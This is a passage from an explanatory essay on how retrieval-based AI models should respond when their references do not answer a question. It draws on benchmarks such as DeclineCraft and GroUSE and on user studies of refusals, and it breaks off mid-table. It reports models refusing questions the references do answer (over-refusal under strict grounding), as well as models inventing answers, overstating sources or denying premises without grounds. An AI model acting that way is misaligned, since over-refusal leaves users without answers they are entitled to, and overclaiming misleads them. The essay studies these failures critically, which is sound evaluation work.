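DeclineCraft has stronger checks. A page created after the cut-off can restate an old fact, so the checking model searches the old wiki once with the fact and once with the question, and rejects the candidate if either search finds the answer. Thakur and colleagues then compared every unanswerable question with the old wiki themselves. They found no answers there but dropped 21 malformed questions, including one about an attack by "a creeper with a diamond sword", a combination that doesn't exist in the game.

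Some of the questions kept in the test set invite a guess by analogy. For example, according to the old wiki, iron tools accept a certain enchantment, and one question asks whether the new copper tools accept it too. "Yes" is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the old pages establishes it. Labeling the pages insufficient is therefore correct by definition, though a response that answers "yes" and says this is a guess would still be useful to the player.

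Even if the documents lack an answer, the model may have learned it in training. Liu and colleagues gave three systems no access to the outside articles and tested them on their own questions (CRUMQs) and UAEval4RAG's. The systems correctly answered 26% to 39% of UAEval4RAG's out-of-database questions and 12% to 19% of CRUMQs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' training. The check could also have missed some answers that were in the collection.

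Lucky guesses probably explain some of it as well. Thakur and colleagues asked models their unanswerable questions without giving them any references. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8% with half marks for partly correct answers. Its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so it can only have guessed from older rules of the game. The other models did no better than this guessing, so the researchers found no sign that any of them had learned the new pages. Without such a baseline, a test can't show whether a model knew an answer or guessed it.

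A question labeled answerable can also have no answer in the references the system receives. DeclineCraft's 700 answerable questions have answers in the old wiki, but the standard search returned the right passage among its five results only 91.0% of the time. On some of the remaining 9%, a system may be right to decline, given the references it received, but it still loses the point. A designer who wants to test the model and not the search engine should give every system the same references and label each question by whether those references answer it.

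### How to build a matched set

Muller and colleagues fixed the references in advance for GroUSE. Of the sixteen versions of each question, ten have references that hold an answer, three have related references that don't, and three have off-topic ones. They started with questions and passages generated from Wikipedia, and one person then edited them and added material from newspapers, interviews and medical papers. To imitate the output of a real search, they left in some off-topic and badly formatted passages and sometimes cut off a passage's last sentence.

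Their approach, together with the checks above, suggests a procedure for building a smaller set around a single question:

1. **Choose a question that models can't answer from training.** A private or invented fact, such as one company's adoption leave, works well. Ask several models the question without references to confirm this.
2. **Write the answering references.** The two sentences that give the 90 and the 60 days are enough.
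3. **Make the related references by replacing only the passage with the answer.** The replacement should have a similar length and reuse the question's main words. "Adoptive parents request paid leave from their manager" is better than the sentence about notifying a manager, because the word "adoptive" no longer gives the label away.
4. **Make the off-topic references by replacing every passage.** Use the same number of passages and the same style, ideally from the same handbook. The two sentences about parking will do.
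5. **Look for the answer in other forms.** "Sixty days", "two-thirds of birth-parent leave" and a table in an appendix would all make the related references sufficient.
6. **Have two people judge each set of references as a whole, without seeing the intended label.** Discard or relabel the cases on which they disagree.
7. **Shuffle the passages, and keep the question and instructions identical across the three cases.**
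8. **Add questions that the unhelpful references do answer.** The related references answer "How many days of leave do birth parents get?", and the parking references answer "When do permits expire?" A model that has merely learned to decline when it sees these passages will now get those questions wrong.

After building many such sets, the designer can test the simple cues on the whole collection, as Chen and colleagues did. Word matching should score near 0.5 at telling answering cases from related ones. It will always separate answering cases from off-topic ones, because sharing few words with the question is much of what makes a passage off-topic. The designer should therefore report results for related and off-topic cases separately, and treat success on the off-topic ones as weaker evidence that a model can judge sufficiency.

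## What should a system say when the references are related but do not answer?

GroUSE gives full marks to two responses when the references are related to the question but don't answer it. One states only that the references contain no answer. The other also adds related information from the references, with citations. Muller and colleagues leave the choice to the model. They instruct it to begin with "No document seems to precisely answer your question" and allow it to add related information with sources.

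In the leave example, the related references give 90 days of paid leave for birth parents and ask employees to notify their manager eight weeks in advance. Here are both good responses and three faulty ones:

| Response | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "The references give no figure for adoptive parents' leave." | Good. It is true and claims nothing more. |
| "The references give no figure for adoptive parents' leave. Birth parents receive 90 days of paid leave (passage 1)." | Good. The added fact is accurate, has a citation and names the group it applies to. |
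| "Adoptive parents receive 90 days of leave (passage 1)." | Unsupported. The passage is about birth parents. |
| "The references don't mention adoptive parents specifically. The leave policy gives 90 days (passage 1)." | Misleading. Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the 90 days apply to everyone. |
| "Leave can depend on several things, so I'm not sure." | Vague. The employee can't tell what the system found or what is missing. |

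GroUSE's criteria would catch the unsupported answer but might well pass the misleading one. A response that declines to answer but adds information gets a "usefulness" score of 1 if the addition is generally related to the question and helps the reader understand the topic, and 0 if it is completely off-topic. A separate "faithfulness" score depends on whether each sentence agrees with the source it cites. Neither score measures what a reader is likely to conclude.

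The vague hedge can pass other tests. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which measures whether models decline questions they can't answer, tells its judge model to accept "I am not sure" as an abstention. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model declined, but an employee needs to know what is missing. *S2G-RAG* (2026) is stricter. Its model checks whether the retrieved documents are sufficient and, if they aren't, must list each missing fact with its type and a short description. The prompt rules out vague statements like "need more information". For the leave question, the entry might be "duration: days of leave for adoptive parents". Including this description would already make the response much better than the hedge.

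Related information can also be absurd. Suppose the references don't say how much leave adoptive parents receive but state that birth parents receive 9,000 days. GroUSE tests such cases with absurd documents that GPT-4 wrote. A response gets full marks if it declines to answer the question and then reports the absurd fact correctly. This checks that the judge model grades the response against the references, even when they are implausible.

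That is a sensible way to test a judge, but a poor guide to how an assistant should respond. As with the 6,000 days of adoption leave earlier, the response should point out the likely mistake, or it could leave out the figure, which doesn't answer the question. Read literally, GroUSE's rules would penalise a remark about the error, because they require a citation for every sentence and no passage supports the remark.

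### Should the response add related information?

Muller and colleagues justify adding related information as a way to avoid frustrating users and keep them engaged. Engagement probably matters more to the company running the assistant than to the person asking, but related information can help that person too. An employee who asks about adoption leave and reads that birth parents get 90 days learns that the search reached the leave policy and that birth parents have their own rule. The employee would then know to ask the HR department about adoption instead of rephrasing the question. The instruction to notify a manager eight weeks ahead may be even more useful, because it is addressed to employees in general.

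The idea goes back to the 1970s, when researchers built programs that turned English questions into database queries. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), Kaplan criticised most of these programs for "stonewalling", or giving narrow, literally correct replies that ignore what the user is trying to find out. In one invented exchange, a user asks which students failed a course in spring 1977, and the program finds none. The user then asks how many passed, and the program replies "Zero". The user has to ask another question to learn that nobody taught the course that term.

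When a query returned nothing, Kaplan's own program, CO-OP, checked the assumptions behind the question. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", it would check parts of the query separately, for example by looking for any linguistics courses in the database. If there were none, it would reply "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

If CO-OP found no false assumption, it could offer the results of a broader question. In a sample session, a department head looking for research money asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of anything, then suggests that the user might be interested in what NASA Headquarters sponsors in other areas, and lists those projects. This reply has the same structure as a GroUSE answer that declines and adds related information. Kaplan covered the subject at greater length in *Cooperative Responses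 from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982).

Broadening a question can mislead, though, if the dropped condition matters. The department head can easily see that the listed projects are not in numerical methods, but dropping "adoptive" from the leave question produces "90 days", which looks like an answer to the original question. People also tend to assume that a helpful speaker mentions a fact because it bears on what they asked, so an employee might take the 90 days as the system's best estimate for adoptive parents, even after reading that the references give no figure for them.

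A system can't rely on readers to catch the mistake. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) showed crowdworkers ten questions with one response each. The responses varied in factual correctness and in whether they came with a valid source. One faulty response recommends Penedès in Spain to a traveller who wants to combine hiking with Malbec wine, and links to a page about wine tasting there, although Penedès doesn't produce Malbec.

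The participants failed to recognise factual errors, and a missing or invalid source did not lower their confidence in a response. The researchers had deliberately made the errors easy to detect and expect errors in real conversations to be harder to spot. The study tested wrong answers, not true facts about a related subject, so it doesn't directly measure the risk of mentioning the 90 days, but it suggests that a citation alone won't protect the employee.

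A better protection is to state the limits of the related fact. *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) applies a principle from Joshi's earlier work to question answering. If a true statement may lead the listener to infer something the speaker believes to be false, the speaker should add information that blocks the inference. Suppose most associate professors have tenure but Sam does not. If someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor, a good reply is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure".

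Nobody can anticipate every false inference, so Joshi and colleagues limit the duty to those that the speaker can check against the facts consulted for the answer. In a RAG system, those facts would be the references. The leave example needs a somewhat stronger principle, because the system has no reason to believe that adoptive parents don't get 90 days. It only lacks evidence that they do. The response should therefore block inferences that the references fail to support, as well as those they contradict. One way to word it is:

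> "The references give no figure for adoptive parents' leave. They give 90 days for birth parents (passage 1) but don't state whether adoptive parents get the same. You could ask HR for the adoption policy."

The answer names the missing fact first, so an employee who stops reading early won't come away with the wrong number. "Birth parents" appears next to the 90 days, and the rest of the sentence adds that the figure may not apply to adoptive parents. GroUSE's standard opening is weaker because it doesn't name the missing fact, and the word "precisely" may suggest that an approximate answer will follow.

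The position of the warning may matter too. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) describes a user study that told readers about a response's limitations either in a sentence at the end or in a separate element resembling a warning message. A sentence at the end seems risky when the references are related but do not answer, because the reader sees the information before the reason to distrust it.

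Sometimes it is better to leave the related fact out. If a parent asks for a child's dose of a medicine and the references give only the adult dose, stating that dose could do serious harm and would help the parent very little. In the leave question, misreading the 90 days would do less harm and be easier to correct, so I would include the figure and state its limits.

Another option is for the system to name a related question it can answer, without giving the figure. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a design for database assistants in which a language model may help interpret the user's question but never produces the value itself. If a request doesn't match any question the system can answer, it declines and lists the nearest ones it can. In the leave example, the response would end with "I can tell you how much leave birth parents get". An employee who wants that figure has to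 ask for it, and so is unlikely to mistake it for the adoption figure. The drawback is an extra exchange, which may annoy someone who would have understood the 90 days correctly.

### Partial answers

Unlike information that is only related, a partial answer resolves some of the question. For the earlier two-part question, where the references give the 60 days but no approver, a good response is "Adoptive parents receive 60 days (passage 1). The references don't name an approver." Opening with "No document seems to precisely answer your question" would be a mistake because it hides that half of the question has an answer. A system that abstains whenever the references don't fully answer the question would be even less helpful, since it would leave out the 60 days.

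A question about a single fact can also have a partial answer. If the references state only that every type of family leave lasts between 30 and 90 days, the response should give that range and add that the references don't give the exact length of adoption leave. The range, unlike the rule for birth parents, applies to the employee and rules out some possibilities.

It is often unclear whether a passage partially answers a question or is only somewhat relevant. The crowdworkers who marked up passages for *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023) found this judgment highly subjective. *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* (2024) treats questions as either answerable or unanswerable, but calls this a simplification and suggests a scale with "partially answerable" in the middle. To use such a scale, a test designer has to specify the parts of a complete answer.

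*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) is a small pilot study of three-part questions whose reference material covers one, two or all three parts. In one of its five scenarios, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. Each scenario has six versions of the material, which makes 30 cases.

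A judge model grades each part of the question separately. If the material covers a part, the response should answer it from the material and add no unsupported claims. If the material doesn't cover a part, the response should make no claim about it, but may stay silent, say "I don't know" or refer the user elsewhere. A hedged claim still counts as a claim, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on your salary." Advice such as "ask HR" is fine unless it asserts a fact.

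In many of the cases, the material seems to support a tempting conclusion that it doesn't establish. In one, the material states that a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same right to healthcare as the applicant. A reader might easily conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family, but the material doesn't state what the payment covers. The 90 days for birth parents in the leave example could mislead a reader in a similar way.

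Mohammadi tested two small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, five times on each case. When the prompt only supplied the reference material, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Claude withheld none.

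Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "no". In the leave example, a model might turn "most adoptive parents receive 60 days" into "adoptive parents receive 60 days". Such errors are hard to notice because the number and the citation are both right.

Unsupported additions are also hard to measure. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, the figures for the same responses were 17% and 19%. One person wrote all 30 cases and both judges come from the same company, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. The instruction nearly eliminated invented answers but did not stop the models from overstating what was in the references.

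A response can also decline correctly but then misstate related information, for example by reporting that "parents receive 90 days" and leaving out the word "birth". The model may drop a qualifier in any sentence it adds, which is a reason to keep the addition short and close to the source's wording.

### Premise denial

A model that finds no mention of something may go further than declining and assert that the thing doesn't exist. A clear example is DeclineCraft's question about how many armor points copper horse armor provides, which the old *Minecraft* wiki pages don't answer. Thakur and colleagues print three real responses:

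- **Abstention.** Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. It added that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists, because the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.
- **Premise denial.** Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. It then offered the figure for golden horse armor, which is 7.
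- **Invented answer.** Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which received no wiki passages for this question, replied that the armor provides 8 points. When it did receive passages, it abstained.

The correct answer is 4. Gemma's response is a good example of declining with related information. It names the four kinds of armor in the text and leaves open whether there is a fifth. Qwen's response uses similar facts but draws a conclusion they don't support, which leads to two further mistakes, a figure of 0 points and an answer about a different item.

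The game's developers added copper horse armor after the date of the wiki snapshot, so the old pages don't mention it even though it exists. Thakur and colleagues argue that a system should allow for the possibility that its references are out of date, unless the user explicitly asks about an earlier version. Similarly, a company may introduce adoption leave after the last handbook update that the assistant can search.

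Something's absence from the references is sometimes evidence that it doesn't exist. For example, an item missing from a complete and current list of a game's items probably doesn't exist. But a RAG system usually sees only a few passages, which may be poorly chosen, and the user's question is itself some evidence that the item exists. People ask about things that don't exist, but they also ask about new things, and the references often aren't enough to tell which kind of thing the user is asking about.

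A denial is justified if the references support it. If the policy reads "Only birth parents are eligible for parental leave," the system can tell the employee that adoptive parents don't get parental leave under it. The handbook in the earlier adoption committee example also justifies correcting the employee's assumption. CO-OP's more cautious reply, "I don't know of any linguistics courses," told the user which assumption had failed in the database without asserting that no such courses existed anywhere.

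Thakur and colleagues count a premise denial as a failure even if it happens to be true, because the model had no grounds for it. A test that rewarded lucky denials would encourage models to deny anything unfamiliar. Some recent model families deny premises often. The researchers did not tell the models that the game might contain items newer than their training, and haven't tested whether such a warning would help.

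The harm depends partly on who reads the response. A player who has just seen copper horse armor in the game will know that a response denying it exists is wrong. An AI agent that uses the response as a step in a longer task may accept it and carry on. An employee is probably somewhere in between, but might still believe a response that says the company has no adoption leave and never ask HR.

### How people react to refusals

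A response can be correct and still disappoint the person who asked. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 participants in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with one prepared response to each. The responses included correct answers, false answers and refusals.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw 2 among the 18 responses, and two saw 4. In each pair, one group saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", or nearly identical wording, while the other also saw a short reason. The reason was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

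In all four groups that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they were not simply fooled.

Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare. Among participants who saw two refusals, average satisfaction with a refusal rose from 1.23 without a reason to 1.91 with one, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants who saw two refusals with reasons were still slightly less satisfied on average across all 18 responses (3.21) than those who saw no refusals (3.38).

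Participants' overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the five groups, so participants who disliked a refusal did not generally dislike the system. Refusals also did not increase trust in the system's other answers, which participants rated as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

These results are a reason not to train or choose models by user satisfaction alone, which could reward a confident "90 days" over an honest refusal. But they probably exaggerate how much employees would prefer a false answer, because the researchers chose the questions and participants lost nothing by receiving a wrong answer. An employee who planned an adoption around 90 days of leave and got 60 would have reason to prefer the refusal.

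The study also did not test grounded answers that offer related information. The refusals contained no citations or facts from sources, and the reasons gave participants no information they could act on. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may give responses their study left out, including partial answers and redirections.

Earlier research that they review gives some indirect support for more informative refusals. Wester and colleagues found that brief denials frustrated people more than responses that gave more information or redirected them. Zheng and colleagues found that people viewed refusals with explanations more favourably than direct ones, though they still preferred the system to comply. Łajewska and colleagues also argue that a system should say when it finds no answer and suggest ways to continue, but their experiment did not compare ways of declining.

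None of these results shows whether mentioning the 90 days helps or misleads. An experiment could show each employee one of three responses: the plain statement, the statement with the 90 days, or a version that also says the figure may not apply to adoptive parents. The employees should then rate their satisfaction, say how many days they think adoptive parents get, and say what they would do next. The related information would be worth including if more of the employees who saw it went on to find the right policy and few of them answered "90".

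## What should a system say when the references are off-topic?

When the references have nothing to do with the question, a good response states that they don't cover it and adds nothing from them. In the leave example, the employee asks about adoptive parents and the search returns two sentences about parking. Test types 5, 9 and 13 in GroUSE use off-topic references like these. Applied to the leave example, they might look like this:

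| Test type | Response | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "The references don't cover leave for adoptive parents." | Good. |
| 9 | "Staff parking is on levels 2 and 3 (passage 1). Permits expire every January (passage 2)." | Wrong. It quotes the passages as if they answered the question. |
| 13 | "The references don't cover leave for adoptive parents. Staff parking is on levels 2 and 3 (passage 1)." | Faulty. It declines correctly but then adds a useless fact. |

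The response that only quotes the parking rules would pass a check that compares each sentence with its source, because both sentences are accurate and cite the right passage, but it fails because it ignores the question. Muller and colleagues give such a response full marks for faithfulness, but only 1 out of 5 for relevancy and 0 for negative rejection, which measures whether a response declines when the references hold no answer.

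Declining to answer and then adding a parking rule is a milder mistake. GroUSE gives it 0 for usefulness, and none of the four earlier evaluation schemes that Muller and colleagues reviewed tests for it. One extra sentence does little harm, but three paragraphs about permits could make the employee miss the only sentence they need.

Naming the subject of the passages can still help. If the system says "My search returned only passages about parking", the employee learns that the search may have gone wrong and that different wording might work better. GroUSE has no test for this, and a strict judge might penalise the mention of parking. But the employee can use this information about the search, unlike details from the passages such as when permits expire.

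### Why the references can be off-topic

The parking passages could have reached the model for several reasons:

- The search missed a document that exists. The handbook might call the benefit "placement leave", or the employee might have typed only "How many days do I get?", which could easily match a rule about permits.
- The collection lacks the subject. The company may have loaded its facilities guide into the assistant and left the leave policy on a separate HR site.
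- The question is outside the system's purpose. The company may have built the assistant for parking and building access, and never meant it to handle leave.

The employee should rephrase the question if the search failed, and ask someone else if the collection lacks the answer or the question is outside the assistant's purpose. The model can recognise a question outside its purpose if the operator's instructions describe what the assistant is for, but it usually can't tell whether the search failed or the collection lacks the answer.

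The response should therefore claim only what the model can check:

| Claim | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| "The passages I was given don't cover adoption leave." | Reading the passages |
| "The handbook doesn't cover adoption leave." | Checking the whole handbook, under every name the policy might have |
| "The company has no adoption leave policy." | A passage that states this, or a complete and current list of the company's policies |

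The parking passages show only that they don't cover the policy the employee asked about. Telling the employee that the company has no such policy would be premise denial, and an employee who believed it could lose 60 days of leave.

The words "no document" in GroUSE's standard opening are ambiguous here. An employee could take them to mean nothing in the handbook, although the model has seen only a few passages. "The passages I was given" is accurate but may puzzle someone who doesn't know how the system works. A clearer version would be:

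> "I searched the handbook and found only passages about parking, so I can't tell you how much leave adoptive parents get. The policy may be in a document that my search missed."

### Absent topics and absent facts

A system that has indexed its whole collection can try to give a more specific explanation. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) describes one that builds a graph of the people, organisations and other named things in its collection and the relations between them. A small language model uses the part of the graph that matches a question to decide whether to answer, ask the user for a missing detail, or abstain. If it abstains, another component writes the explanation, distinguishing between topics that are missing from the collection and topics that are present but lack the necessary fact.

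In the leave example, the two explanations might be "The handbook doesn't cover parental leave" and "The handbook covers parental leave but gives no figure for adoptive parents". The distinction helps the employee decide whether to look for a different document or ask HR about a gap in the policy.

It is difficult to establish that a topic is absent. In one of Baidya's examples, a user asks whether a contract prohibits reverse engineering. The model finds nothing relevant in the graph and abstains, with the explanation that the clause is "entirely absent from the knowledge base". Abstaining is correct because this contract doesn't mention reverse engineering, but the explanation is probably too broad. The knowledge base pools text from many contracts, and by Baidya's figures, about 14% of the contracts in the same dataset address reverse engineering.

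The graph also supplied no context for 14,386 of the answerable questions, nearly half of them. Baidya found these when preparing the training data and removed them before training and testing the model, so the test results don't show how often the system would wrongly report that a topic is absent.

The system can also mistake an absent fact for an available one. Asked for Iceland's GDP, it found the country's location and a nickname in the graph, but not its GDP. It still classified the question as answerable, and the answering component made up a figure. Separate explanations are a good idea, but until the check behind them is more reliable, "my search found nothing about leave" is safer than "the handbook doesn't cover leave".

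### Where to send the user

Besides listing the nearest answerable requests, as described earlier, Wu gives two options for a system that declines. It can hand the user over to a person, or let a language model attempt an answer that is clearly marked as different from the system's usual ones. Wu's sketch of a system for hospital wards sends unanswerable requests to an on-call analyst, and a sketch for company finance points the user to the report that covers the question.

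Suggesting similar requests works in Wu's design because the system can check which of its few thousand fixed question templates fit. A typical RAG system has no such templates. If it based its suggestions on off-topic references, they would be off-topic too, such as an offer to tell the employee when parking permits expire.

The operator can instead write a short description of the subjects the assistant covers, so that it can reply, "I can help with parking, building access and IT. For leave, please contact HR." Referring the leave question to HR is probably best, since HR almost certainly knows the answer. The contact details should come from the operator or the documents, because an invented email address would be another unsupported claim.

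### Should the system search again?

If the search missed the leave policy, a second search with different words might find it. But if the policy isn't in the collection, the second search will still return something, perhaps the sentences about birth parents, which the model could easily mistake for the answer.

Thakur and colleagues measured the benefit and the cost of further searching on DeclineCraft, their test about *Minecraft*. They ran 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 40 configurations. In one condition, a model received five passages from a single search. In the other, it started with the same five, judged whether they were sufficient, and could request up to two more rounds. The averages were:

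| | One search | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denial on unanswerable questions | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none. On DeclineCraft's 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, the extra rounds gained the equivalent of about 6 correct answers but lost 30 correct abstentions. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, extra rounds with these effects help overall only when fewer than about 7% of questions are unanswerable. The threshold would be lower for a company that considers an invented leave figure worse than an unnecessary "I don't know".

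Further searches can lead a system from a correct reply to a wrong one. In one case, a player asked about the "archetypes" of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the game's developers added after the date of the wiki snapshot. After one search, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly replied that the context didn't contain the answer. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, claimed that people sometimes call the Magma Cube a Sulfur Cube, and listed its three sizes. The Sulfur Cube has twelve archetypes, which depend on the block it absorbs.

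Thakur and colleagues warn that their comparison can't isolate the cause of the overall drop. A model that searches again writes new queries, reads more text and responds to an extra prompt about whether the context is sufficient to answer, rather than whether the model should answer at all.

The additional text may explain part of the drop in correct abstention. In a group of 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with the extra rounds of searching. In a different group of eight models, moving from five to ten passages lowered correct abstention by 2.5 percentage points and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Fetching more passages at once may be a better trade-off than searching repeatedly, although the two groups are not directly comparable.

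*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without search and found a similar trade-off. Half of its 1,188 questions were unanswerable. Some of these asked about things nobody knows yet, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

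When the models could search up to ten times per question, their average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues also varied the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy jumped with the first search and peaked at around seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse.

Poor search results mostly made models less efficient in a test by Xie and colleagues. Six models searched a noisy collection of text that excluded Wikipedia. Each correct response cost 3.6 times as much as with an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, counting both text processed and searches. The rate of correct abstention was almost identical, at 50.1% and 50.2%, and was lowest with live web search, at 46.5%. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model recognise that a question has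 no answer, while the web offers a confusing mixture of evidence.

More searching also rarely proves that there is nothing to find, because documents seldom state what nobody knows or what they leave out. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the model, when all the evidence was of this kind, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it appeared to support an answer.

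A company could write such a document, for example a page that reads "This handbook does not cover leave. See the HR site." When Xie and colleagues added ten synthetic documents of this general kind for each question, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, possibly because the search ranked these documents too low. A page about leave might do better in a handbook that has no other pages on the subject.

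Neither study directly tests what to do after an off-topic first search. DeclineCraft's first search usually returned pages related to the player's situation, and more searching could not have answered most of the unanswerable questions in the other study. But a plainly off-topic result is a good reason to suspect the search failed, so one more attempt seems reasonable for a question the handbook should cover. The system could search for "adoption policy" or "parental leave" and then check the new passages against the employee's original question, so that it doesn't answer with a rule for birth parents.

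If the second search also fails, the response can list the terms the system tried. An employee who knows the company calls the benefit "placement leave" can then supply that term.

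## May a system answer from its own knowledge instead?

When every search fails, the model may still be able to answer from its training. It can't do this for one company's adoption leave, because no training data contains the figure. Suppose instead that the employee asks how many weeks of unpaid leave US federal law guarantees to adoptive parents. The handbook doesn't mention the law, but the model's training data almost certainly included the fact that the Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees 12 weeks. Test designers disagree about whether the assistant should reply "12 weeks".

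The dispute concerns one cell of a two-by-two table:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The references hold the answer** | Answer and cite the references | Answer and cite the references |
| **The references don't hold the answer** | Disputed | Abstain |

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* illustrates the disputed case with a question about when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The model's own knowledge includes the date, 20 February, but the passage it receives only describes the monobob, a one-person bobsled race that debuted at those Games. The model replies "I don't know". This reply counts as over-refusal in the study, but it would be correct under GroUSE's rules.

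Researchers can't look up which column a question belongs in, so they estimate it by asking the model the question without any references. In the Olympics study, they drew 16 answers to each question and sorted the questions into four grades, from "highly known" to "unknown". They expected the model to answer questions in the top two grades and decline the rest. The border between these two groups is somewhat arbitrary, because a model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

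### Answering only from the references

GroUSE and RefusalBench both require strict grounding, meaning the model must decline unless the references support an answer. Fox (2024), in *Evaluating RAG chat apps*, illustrates why an operator might want this. An employee asks a chat app that works from a company's internal handbooks whether to stay home from work with the flu. The handbooks contain no advice on this, but the app answers "Yes", adds general advice and cites the closest passages it has, which are about health insurance.

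This is sensible medical advice, but the employee asked the company's own assistant and could easily mistake the reply for company policy, perhaps assuming that the absence will be paid. The citations make this mistake more likely. Fox writes that the company would prefer the app to say it doesn't know, so that employees aren't misled.

Strict grounding also makes errors easier to find and fix. An employee can check a cited passage, and the company can correct an outdated page. Neither can inspect or edit what the model learned in training.

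One drawback of a strict instruction is that it can lead models to decline questions that the references do answer. When Thakur and colleagues used RefusalBench's prompt on DeclineCraft, their *Minecraft* test, the models declined many of the answerable questions. The search had missed the right passage for only about one in eleven of these questions.

Even strict grounding can't exclude all outside knowledge. If the handbook gives adoptive parents 60 working days, an assistant should be able to tell an employee with a five-day week that this is 12 weeks, without needing a passage about the length of a week. The rule is about facts that a reader would want a source for.

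### Using both sources

Thakur and colleagues argue the opposite, that a system should abstain when its references and parametric knowledge together can't support an answer. *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), practical advice from hamel.dev, likewise counts a question as answerable if the answer is in the supplied context or in the model's general knowledge.

The best argument for letting a system answer from its own knowledge is that people usually ask a question because they want the answer. Someone who asks a search assistant when the Olympics ended doesn't care whether the date came from a web page or from training. If the model can reliably give the date, refusing to do so leaves the user without an answer just because the search failed.

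Some questions also need one fact from the references and another from the model's own knowledge. Suppose an employee asks how many weeks of leave adoptive parents get, and the handbook reads only "Adoptive parents receive the unpaid leave required by federal law." An assistant limited to the handbook could only repeat that sentence. An assistant that may also use its own knowledge could add that the law guarantees eligible employees 12 weeks.

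DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions avoid this dispute because the answers are missing from the old wiki and, as far as the researchers could tell, from the models' training. A model should therefore decline them whether or not it may answer from its own knowledge. That permission matters for the answerable questions, where a model gets credit for remembering a fact that the search missed.

To answer from memory, a model has to judge whether its memory is reliable, and models do this badly. Thakur and colleagues also ran their test without any wiki passages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on the answerable questions, which covered older facts about the game, with 54.1%. But it attempted 97.6% of them, so users had almost no sign of which answers were wrong. On the unanswerable questions, it acknowledged that it lacked the answer only 3.7% of the time.

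A system is better at abstaining correctly when it consults its references first than when it relies on memory alone, even if the references lack the answer. Across all 40 configurations, correct abstention averaged 17.1% without passages and 56.4% with five.

### Answering with a label

A middle course is to give the answer but mark it as coming from outside the references. For the question about federal law, the assistant could reply:

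> "The handbook doesn't cover this. My general knowledge is that federal law guarantees eligible employees 12 weeks of unpaid leave after an adoption. HR can confirm whether you qualify."

The employee gets the fact and knows that the company hasn't vouched for it. Wu's design for database assistants, described earlier, includes a similar option.

Strict tests would still mark this response down. Fox scores responses from one to five stars by how clearly they convey a lack of knowledge, and four stars is a pass. Her scoring prompt gives three stars to a sample reply that states that the sources hold no answer but then guesses that the Mediterranean diet includes some fats. GroUSE requires a citation for every sentence, and the sentence about federal law can't have one.

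Readers may also overlook the label. In an experiment by Łajewska and colleagues, missing sources did not lower people's confidence. An explicit label is probably harder to miss than an absent citation, especially if it comes before the fact it applies to.

A more serious problem is that the label shows where a claim comes from but not how reliable it is. A model asked about adoption leave at this company could reply, "From general knowledge, adoptive parents usually get the same leave as birth parents, so probably 90 days." The label is accurate, but the answer is a guess about a rule the model has no information on. A labelled answer is useful if the fact is public and the model can recall it reliably. If the fact is private, the model should not answer, even with a label.

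### A handbook assistant and a search assistant

The best rule depends on what people use the system for. Here is how each rule might work for the flu question and the Olympics question, with references that answer neither:

| Rule | Handbook assistant, asked about the flu | Search assistant, asked about the Olympics |
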